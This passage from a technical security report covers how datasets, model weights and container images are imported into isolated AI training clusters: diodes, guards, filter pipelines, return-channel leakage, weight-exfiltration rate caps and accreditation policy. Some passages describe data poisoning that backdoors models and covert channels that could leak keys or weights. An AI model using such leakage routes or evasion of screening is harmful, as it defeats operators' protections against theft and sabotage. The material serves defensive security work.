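Physical media can be faster still. Suppose staff use solid-state drives that hold 30 terabytes and read or write 3 gigabytes a second. A petabyte needs 34 of them. Each drive takes 2.8 hours to fill and another 2.8 to read, so if staff handle four at a time, the whole import takes about 50 hours plus the journey. If they have the equipment to handle all 34 at once, it takes under six hours plus the journey.

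Carrying drives across the boundary, however, gives up both the protocol break and the diode. A drive contains a small computer with its own software, and the high-side machine has to communicate with it directly. Data can also move in both directions, so malicious code on the high side could copy the cluster's weights onto the drive. A 30-terabyte drive has room for 15 checkpoints of 2 terabytes. Drives that enter should therefore never leave unless they have been shredded. Australian Signals Directorate (2025) rules call for scanning manually imported data for malicious and active content and quarantining anything that fails. Staff can avoid the hardware risk by reading the drives on a low-side machine and sending the contents through a diode, but then the import is only as fast as the diode.

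### Link speed and inspection speed

A diode's speed is the rate at which bits cross the boundary. A guard also has to open and check the files, which usually takes longer. OPSWAT's *Cross Domain Solutions* says that "data volume isn't a problem" and advertises a scanning station for removable media that handles over 13,000 files a minute. At that rate, scanning a billion images would take 53 days, while a 10-gigabit link could carry them in 22 hours.

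Forcepoint's *Does Your Transfer Guard Raise The Bar?*, a 2020 brochure, shows how hard guard speeds are to interpret. One sentence gives both 9 gigabytes a second and "above 1.5 Gigabits in less than six minutes". At the first rate, moving 100 terabytes would take about three hours. The second could be as low as 4 megabits a second, at which the same transfer would take six years. The sentence doesn't make clear which figure applies to large unstructured files. An operator should ask for a rate measured on its own file types with every filter switched on.

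Besides making a large import safer, a simple format makes it practical, because the checks can keep up with the link. Four hardware verifiers for token numbers, each handling 3.2 gigabits a second, can fill a 10-gigabit link, whereas the JSON verifier would need over 400 copies.

### Filters in series and in parallel

In a linear pipeline, a file passes through a series of filters that do different jobs, such as identifying its type, scanning for malware and checking the format. If one filter has a gap, the others may not cover it. In a redundant pipeline, separately built filters all do the same job, and the file passes only if every one accepts it.

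The NSA reportedly requires three independent filtering pipelines to process all information, a "rule of three" described in Owl Cyber Defense's *New Rules for Sharing Data with High Threat Networks*. The document counts any unclassified defence network with an internet connection as a high threat network. Read literally, it applies the rule to data flowing back to such a network, which would make it a rule about exports, and it doesn't clearly extend the rule to imports. Forcepoint's brochure mentions only two independent filters for each data type.

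For an import of 100 terabytes, three pipelines have to process 300 terabytes in total. This needn't take three times as long. If the filters run one after another, the second can check one file while the first checks the next, so the whole sequence runs at the speed of its slowest filter. But it does take more equipment. If one machine can inspect a gigabit a second, keeping up with a 10-gigabit link takes ten machines for one pipeline and 30 for three. Owl Cyber Defense's *A Brief Note on Raise the Bar and One-Way Transfer* acknowledges that the stricter US rules affect cost and performance.

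False alarms also add up. If each filter wrongly rejects a different 1 per cent of files, the three together reject 3 per cent. A web dataset can still be useful without those files. But if a checkpoint's files were rejected at the same rate, a checkpoint split into 100 files would have about a 5 per cent chance of getting through whole.

In return, attacks are less likely to succeed, though by how much is uncertain. Three filters that each miss one attack in 100 would together miss only one in a million if their misses were independent, but they seldom are. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 programs that students had written separately from one specification, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain. Three filters that all rely on the same image library would share its flaws. And no filter will catch a poisoned page if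 nobody knows how to detect one.

Most checks on individual files can run in parallel on as many machines as the operator can afford. These include format checks, malware scans, signature checks and conversion. Other checks need information about the whole import:

- The manifest check has to confirm that no file is missing, added or repeated.
- The search for duplicates compares each document with all the others.
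- A count of web addresses, which might expose a large poisoning attack, has to combine totals from every machine.
- For a split checkpoint, the verifier has to confirm that each tensor is in exactly one file.

Machines can do much of this work separately and merge short summaries at the end, but the operator can't release any of the data until the merge finishes. Large single files cause a different delay, because an ordinary hash has to process a file from start to finish, as does much decompression software. Publishers can help by splitting checkpoints into pieces and hashing the pieces in a tree.

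### Inspecting a copy

Some files lose their value if a guard converts them. OPSWAT describes a design for container archives, disk images and firmware, which it calls "toxic workload handling":

1. The system wraps the incoming file, for example by encrypting it, so that no program can run it.
2. It makes two identical wrapped copies.
3. One copy goes to an isolated environment, where tools unwrap it and inspect it.
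4. The other waits untouched in a landing zone.
5. Only a verdict of clean or dirty comes back. If the verdict is clean, the system unwraps the waiting copy and releases it.

Transform and verify works the other way round, because it discards the original file and lets only the converted data through.

The two designs fail differently. Transformation usually destroys malware that no scanner recognises, along with the original file, but an attacker who takes over the converter can rewrite the data. In OPSWAT's design, an attacker who takes over the inspection environment can't change the waiting copy. They can only give a false verdict, which releases a harmful file only if one is already waiting. But the design relies entirely on detection, so any harmful file that the inspection tools miss enters intact. OPSWAT states that no unverified content ever enters the high side, but "verified" here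 only means that the tools found nothing.

For AI imports, transformation suits datasets and pickle checkpoints, where the cluster needs only the text or the numbers. Inspecting a copy suits packages and container images. It also suits checkpoints already in safetensors format, because the publisher's signature stays valid on an unchanged file. The landing zone should compute its own hash of the waiting copy and release it only if the verdict includes that hash. Otherwise an attacker could have the tools inspect one file and the system release another. Keeping two copies doubles the storage, which matters far more for a petabyte of video than for a 20-gigabyte container image.

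### What travels back

Airbus (2025) advertises a software diode that immediately returns standard HTTP status codes to show users whether a transfer succeeded, failed or was forwarded. This makes faults much easier to fix, but some information then travels back to the sender.

The harm this does depends on which machine chooses the code. If the low-side half of the guard reports that it received the file, the reply contains nothing from the high side. If the high side reports the result, malicious code there may be able to choose it. Each choice among three codes conveys about 1.6 bits, so at one file a second an attacker could extract a 256-bit encryption key in under three minutes. Even at 1,000 files a second, extracting 2 terabytes of weights would take about 320 years. Such a channel therefore mainly endangers keys and passwords.

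The timing of replies can leak information too. In 1993 Myong Kang and Ira Moskowitz of the US Naval Research Laboratory designed a "pump" that stores incoming messages and acknowledges them at partly random intervals, so that malicious code on the high side can signal much less through delays.

Download requests carry more information than status codes. A high-side request for one model out of two million conveys about 21 bits, so malicious code could leak the same key in 13 requests. Even a legitimate request reveals what the team is working on. An internal mirror of approved publishers' releases avoids most of these requests, and a researcher can type the rest by hand on a separate low-side computer.

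Error reports are harder to avoid, because staff can't resend missing pieces unless they know which ones are missing. Everfox lists the separation of import and export flows among the UK principles, and Owl Cyber Defense describes separate one-way hardware for each direction. An operator can treat the error report as a small, separate export. If a 100-terabyte dataset is split into 800,000 pieces, each piece number needs 20 bits, so a weekly report with exactly 100 slots, padded when fewer pieces are missing, contains 2,000 bits. That could still hold several cryptographic keys, so a person should compare the report with the receiver's log before it leaves. Alternatively, the operator can add more repair data and send no error report.

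### What the SL5 draft leaves open

In the SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues prohibit all external network connections to the protected network under SC-7, NIST's control on boundary protection. Under SC-7(10), on preventing data theft, they require hardware that caps how fast data can leave a Weight Enclave. The cap should make stealing a model impractically slow even if nobody notices the attempt. This works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that legitimately have to leave.

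The draft doesn't give a number for the cap. If the weights take up 2 terabytes and the operator wants stealing them to take ten years, the cap is about 51 kilobits a second, enough for roughly 1,600 tokens of plain text a second. An attacker who compressed the weights to a quarter of their size could steal them in two and a half years. To stay under the cap, Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, or combining results inside the enclave before sending them out. Transfers that would exceed the cap have to go by encrypted physical media.

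The cap applies only to outbound data, but it also affects imports because an ordinary network transfer typically returns one acknowledgement for every two packets. At 10 gigabits a second, those acknowledgements produce about 210 megabits a second of outbound traffic, or some 4,000 times the cap. Even if the software acknowledged only once every 64 kilobytes, the outbound traffic would be nearly 200 times the cap. An enclave that imports data quickly over a network therefore needs a protocol that sends almost nothing back, which programs for diodes already provide.

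The draft also requires that screened data leave the staging area by a route that nobody can use to bypass the screening. It doesn't specify the mechanism, so a diode, a two-way guard or a box of encrypted drives could each carry the data to the internal network. It leaves open whether a diode counts as a prohibited external connection and whether the internal network may send error reports back to the staging area.

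A two-way guard fits the ban worst, since it keeps a path open in both directions. If the ban is meant to prevent theft, a diode is better than drives because it can't carry anything out. If the ban is also meant to keep attackers from reaching internal systems, both diodes and drives carry some risk, and the drives' own electronics add to it. A reasonable reading of the ban would allow a diode from the staging area for regular imports and reserve drives for the occasional petabyte-scale import that the diode can't deliver in time.

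## Accrediting each flow

On a classified US network, an operator can't open one of these import routes until an official has approved the flow and accepted its risk. This approval works well for the weather messages, because each one closely resembles the messages that testers tried. But a new checkpoint or container image can be harmful in a way that no earlier one was, even if it arrives in the same format.

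### What US officials approve

*Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)* (Adam, 2024) describes the accreditation process for the Pentagon's networks. It starts with a full laboratory assessment of the guard itself, in which testers try every feature, including those the customer doesn't plan to use. If the maker later changes the guard, a smaller assessment covers all changes since the last test. The NSA's cross-domain office oversees this testing, and an agency can deploy only guards on the office's baseline list.

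A listed guard still needs a ruleset, the specific checks for the data it will carry. Adam counts ruleset testing as a separate kind of test. Testers also examine the guard where it will operate, or at the depot where staff configure it. They might find that someone left a second file type enabled.

The last step is a decision by an authorizing official, the senior person responsible for the risk to a network. This official weighs the remaining risk against the need for the data. Several officials may have to agree if the guard connects networks with different owners. After approval, the operator has to patch the guard regularly, accept compliance visits and go through re-accreditation every year.

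Public figures on time and cost are scarce. Adam estimates that a new guard takes at least two to five years to build and costs millions of dollars. He says that buying a listed guard is usually fastest and that modifying one is generally cheaper and quicker than building one, but he gives no times for either. AFRL's *X-ARBITOR*, an undated announcement from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, reports that the laboratory's new guard went through "months" of assessment before it joined the list.

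Neither source gives a time for ruleset testing, site testing or the official's decision. These steps matter most for AI imports, because an operator would usually be adding a flow to an existing guard. There seems to be no good public basis for saying whether adding a flow takes three weeks or a year.

### When one approval can cover many transfers

The argument for approving a flow once and then letting it run has four premises:

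1. The data type is fixed, so tomorrow's file is the kind that testers tried.
2. The checks are complete for that type, so a file that passes can't do harm.
3. The use is known, so the official can estimate the damage if a bad file gets through anyway.
4. Changes are rare, so the approval stays valid for much longer than it took to obtain.

If the weather service sends one message a minute, one approval covers over half a million messages between annual re-accreditations. Four AI imports show how far the same reasoning extends. The first is a weekly dataset of 200,000 news articles, which a converter turns into plain text records with the same fields each time. The others are a newly released open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), a container image that engineers outside rebuild every night with the latest packages, and a set of microscope images that one research team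 wants to import once.

| Import | Is the type fixed? | Are the checks complete? | Is the use known? | Are changes rare? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly news dataset | Yes, after conversion | For structure only | At first | Yes for the format, no for the articles |
| New open-weight model | Yes, if the architecture is already known | For the weights file only | Seldom | No |
| Nightly container build | Only the packaging | No | Yes | No |
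| One-off research dataset | Yes | For structure, if someone writes a converter | Yes | Yes, since there is only one transfer |

Adam suggests that anyone planning a transfer between domains first check whether they have specifications for its protocols and data formats. The team importing news has them, because the converted records keep the same fields even if a publisher redesigns its website and the raw pages change. The team importing containers can specify the archive and its settings file, but the programs inside could be anything. An approval for "container images" is therefore hardly more specific than an approval for "files". Models fall in between, because a new architecture needs a new list of tensors and often new code, which is a second flow.

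The checks on the weather messages were also incomplete, but planners could catch a false temperature. Nobody reads 200,000 news articles a week with the same care. The news dataset grows by 10.4 million articles a year. To plant 250 poisoned ones in that time, the number that was enough in Souly and colleagues' experiments, an attacker would need to place about five a week, and every weekly file would still match the approved specification.

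A dataset or model is also easier to put to a new use than a weather report. Suppose an official approves the news dataset for training a model that summarises articles. A year later, another team uses the same data to train an agent that runs commands, where a backdoor in the data could do far more damage. Open-weight models have this problem from the start, because people choose them for their range of uses. An official can limit the approval to one use, such as translation without access to other programs. The high side then needs to enforce the limit, for example by having the training and serving software check a list of permitted uses before loading an item.

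Frequent changes cause the most obvious trouble. If each nightly image needed its own approval and each approval took 90 days, 90 applications would be in progress at any time. Each image would arrive 90 days old, so the cluster's software would always be missing the last three months of fixes. The microscope images never change, but 90 days of paperwork may be out of proportion to a two-day experiment.

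Only the news dataset resembles a traditional flow, and the old kind of approval still makes sense for it as long as separate screening covers the content. For the other three flows, the official needs to approve something broader or rely on work someone else has done.

### Approving a class of flows

An official can approve a description of permitted flows instead of approving each flow individually. The description might cover plain text that uses only listed characters, up to 100 terabytes, from approved publishers, for training on the research cluster. Staff can then import any new dataset that fits the description without a new application. This also helps with the microscope images, which belong to the same class as any other image dataset once a converter has turned them into bitmaps of an approved size.

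The official no longer considers each source and purpose, so the assurance depends on whether staff apply the description of the class honestly. Staff facing a deadline have a reason to interpret it loosely. Testers can restore some assurance by trying files at the limits of the class, such as the largest permitted file and files containing every permitted character. Auditors can also check past imports. If they pick 60 at random from a large number and all 60 fit the description, they can be 95 per cent confident that no more than about 5 per cent of all those imports broke it.

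A class also needs limits on use. "Safetensors files for listed architectures" specifies the format precisely but covers both a small translation model and the model that will write the operator's security software. Splitting the class by what the models are allowed to do takes little work and keeps the official's attention on the second kind.

### Approving the pipeline and its change process

Some software changes every night, but the pipeline that checks it changes less often. An official can approve that pipeline, including the converters and scanners, the people who run them and the rules for changing any part. The pipeline then accepts or rejects each software image. The Pentagon's Iron Bank registry already works partly this way.

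The process for changing the pipeline matters as much as the pipeline. Adding the hash of a new release from an approved publisher could be automatic, while adding a publisher could require two members of staff. A new file format, or any change to the verifier, would go back to the official and the testers. The testers already have an assessment for changed guards that suits this purpose. The US testing programme also has a category called modular pipeline component testing. Judging by its name, this might let an operator replace one scanner without retesting the rest.

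Under this arrangement, nobody outside the operator's team looks at a new item before it enters. One fault can also affect every item the pipeline admits. If the pipeline admits 40 items a week and a faulty rule stays in place for six weeks, staff have to find and recheck 240 items, along with any models trained from them. Good intake records make that possible, but they don't undo damage already done.

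Planted test files are better evidence that a pipeline works than a description of it. If staff plant 300 harmless imitations of a known attack over a year and the pipeline stops all of them, it probably misses fewer than 1 per cent of attacks of that kind. An outside team should choose some of the files, because the engineers who wrote a filter are likely to overlook the same cases when they test it.

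The Pentagon's new rules for software development add another kind of evidence. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that an instruction that took effect on 8 September requires software projects to record the AI models, versions and significant datasets they used to write or test code. The record goes into an evidence package, much like an SBOM. The instruction treats AI-generated code as unverified input and requires a person to approve AI-generated changes to security-critical functions. A verifier is such a function, so an operator who lets a coding agent maintain the import pipeline should apply the same rule there.

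### Continuous authorization

An ordinary authorization expires or comes up for renewal on a set date, but a continuous authorization stays valid as long as monitoring shows that the system still meets the official's conditions. The Pentagon has allowed this for some software systems since 2022, when it asked in a memo for continuous monitoring, active defence against attacks and an approved method of building software.

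For an import route, the monitor could compare the verifier's hash with the approved version and check the log for gaps. The operator should also decide beforehand which results will stop the flow, such as a planted test file reaching the high side. Without such rules, the authorization would in effect be permanent.

The operator gives up a set date on which somebody examines the whole arrangement afresh. People gradually stop noticing whatever the monitor doesn't measure. The monitor can show that a scanner ran on every file last month, but not that attackers have learned to evade the scanner, and a poisoned dataset wouldn't set off an alarm. A yearly assessment by testers who didn't design the monitoring would restore part of that fresh examination, as would rescanning old data when a better detector appears.

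Much of the monitoring data comes from the isolated high side, so an official who works outside it can see that data only through an export. Giving the official's staff a place on the high side is simpler than opening another outward flow.

### Reusing another body's approval

Reciprocity means that one organisation accepts another's approval or test results without repeating the work. Agencies already practise it when they buy a guard from the baseline list, because they rely on someone else's laboratory tests. Adam also reports that US authorizing officials are pushing strongly to replace local guards with shared services, to reduce long-term security and upkeep costs.

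An agency can most reliably reuse another agency's findings when they concern facts that are the same everywhere. If one agency has confirmed that a checkpoint with a certain hash is a valid safetensors file, a second gains little by checking again, except protection against a mistake or a dishonest report. It is much less safe for the second agency to rely on the first's decision to accept a risk. Suppose the first agency approved the model to translate documents that a linguist would read afterwards, and the second wants it to operate computers. The first agency's official did not consider the damage a hidden command could do in the second use.

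The second agency needs the test report, not just the certificate, to judge how much of an approval applies. The report should give the exact hashes, the configuration, the permitted use, the faults that remained and the date. The second agency can then test only what differs. It also needs to hear about later discoveries, because a mistake in an approval that ten agencies have copied can affect all ten. Someone therefore has to keep a list of who relied on each approval.

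Reciprocity works best for things that don't change unnoticed between inspections, such as the walls of a secure room. A US intelligence community standard cited in the SL5 draft covers both the accreditation of secure rooms and their reciprocal use by other agencies. Reciprocity works less well for a container image, which can change every night.

### What US law and policy now require

Section 6601 of the US defence act for 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, requires the NSA's director to develop guidance for defending AI against theft or sabotage by hostile states. Its scope includes the AI supply chain, and therefore imports (ETO AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")*, 2025). But it sets no deadline, and cooperation with companies is voluntary.

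Section 6603 is more relevant to model imports. It extends the intelligence agencies' AI policies "to the greatest extent possible" to publicly available models in classified environments (ETO AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603*). The agencies' chief AI officer, or another designated officer, must set standards for testing models in proportion to risk, and for secure computers on which agencies can test a model before they acquire it. This testing could supply common evidence for reciprocity. However, the section applies only to the intelligence community, and it covers testing the model rather than approving the route by which it enters.

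The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes a requirement for mandatory timelines when authorizing officials handle cloud-hosted systems. The timelines might apply to the shared guard services that some cloud companies run for the government, but they appear not to apply to a guard that an agency runs itself on a local network. The act also bars the Pentagon from using AI from DeepSeek and from certain countries, including China and Russia, unless the defence secretary grants a waiver, so an authorizing official can't accept that risk alone, even if the test results are good.

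The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 sets the most demanding deadline, calling for the latest models to be in use within 30 days of their public release and making this a primary criterion for buying them. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would put the same figure into law as an objective. Section 1512 of the bill would create a "rapid deployment framework" for AI on platforms that serve several parts of the department, so a training cluster for a single programme would not qualify.

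The framework combines most of the alternatives above. It calls for officials to reuse documents from earlier authorizations and to give a new system credit for protections its platform already provides. It also includes continuous monitoring and a registry of each system's versions and security status. It keeps adversarial testing and supply chain checks, and existing test requirements still apply. The department would have to measure how long each stage takes and report to Congress every year through 2030, which might finally make those times public.

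A 2-terabyte checkpoint crosses a 10-gigabit link in under half an hour, which leaves nearly all of the 30 days for testing and decisions. That may be enough for a familiar architecture on an approved pipeline, but it is very short for ruleset changes that need laboratory work, if those typically take months. If the leading model changes every month, as the Pentagon's Emil Michael said, even a process that meets the deadline will often deliver a model just as a better one appears.

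The framework was still a proposal in early December. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that it was in the bill the House committee approved. By mid-October, the full House had passed its version of the bill and the Senate's committee had passed another (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The House committee released a final text on 8 December, but the two chambers still disagreed about how to pass it (Smith, 2026, *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*). Negotiators can change or drop House provisions in a final text, so operators should not plan around the May wording.

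### Companies that approve their own imports

A private AI company has no outside authorizing official for its own training cluster. If it hosts a model for a classified customer, the government accredits the hosting environment but not the cluster where the company trained the model.

For secure buildings, Thiergart and colleagues give the accrediting role to the company's chief security officer or site security manager. They list as an open question whether such self-certification "provides meaningful security assurance compared to government accreditation". For imports, the same company may, under the draft, choose the detection threshold, run the detector and decide whether the result is good enough.

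There is a reasonable case for letting the company accredit its own flows. It understands its training software better than an outside inspector would, can decide within hours, and loses a great deal if somebody steals or sabotages its model. Government accreditation doesn't guarantee security, and a slow process could encourage staff to find ways around it.

The main objection is that the company doesn't bear all the harm. If a poisoned dataset puts a backdoor in a widely used model, customers and the public suffer too. A security chief also works for executives who may want the data in the cluster quickly. Government officials also face pressure to deliver, but a rival's product launch doesn't threaten their employer.

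A company can reduce this conflict by separating the people who request an import from those who approve it, and by having the approver report directly to the board. The SL5 draft requires two people to authorise certain sensitive operations, and a company could extend that rule to new import classes and changes to the verifier. Two employees under the same manager provide less protection than two who report to different managers. The company could also hire outsiders to plant test files and let them report the results to the board or major customers without edits by the security team.

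The US government has so far preferred guidance to approval. The NSA's work under section 6601 may help companies choose controls, but they don't have to follow it. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a bill that would direct the defence secretary to create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors. The reports would give the Pentagon more information about models it already uses, but it would not be approving a company's imports before training.

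An independent accreditor would still face the technical gaps that weaken self-certification. Thiergart and colleagues also consider it an open question how to test or certify that a detector withstands deliberate evasion, and how to track processing when a company begins importing a new kind of data. An outside body could confirm that a company follows its own rules and that the verifier rejects malformed files, but it could not certify that a dataset is free of poisoned data, because there is no accepted test for that.
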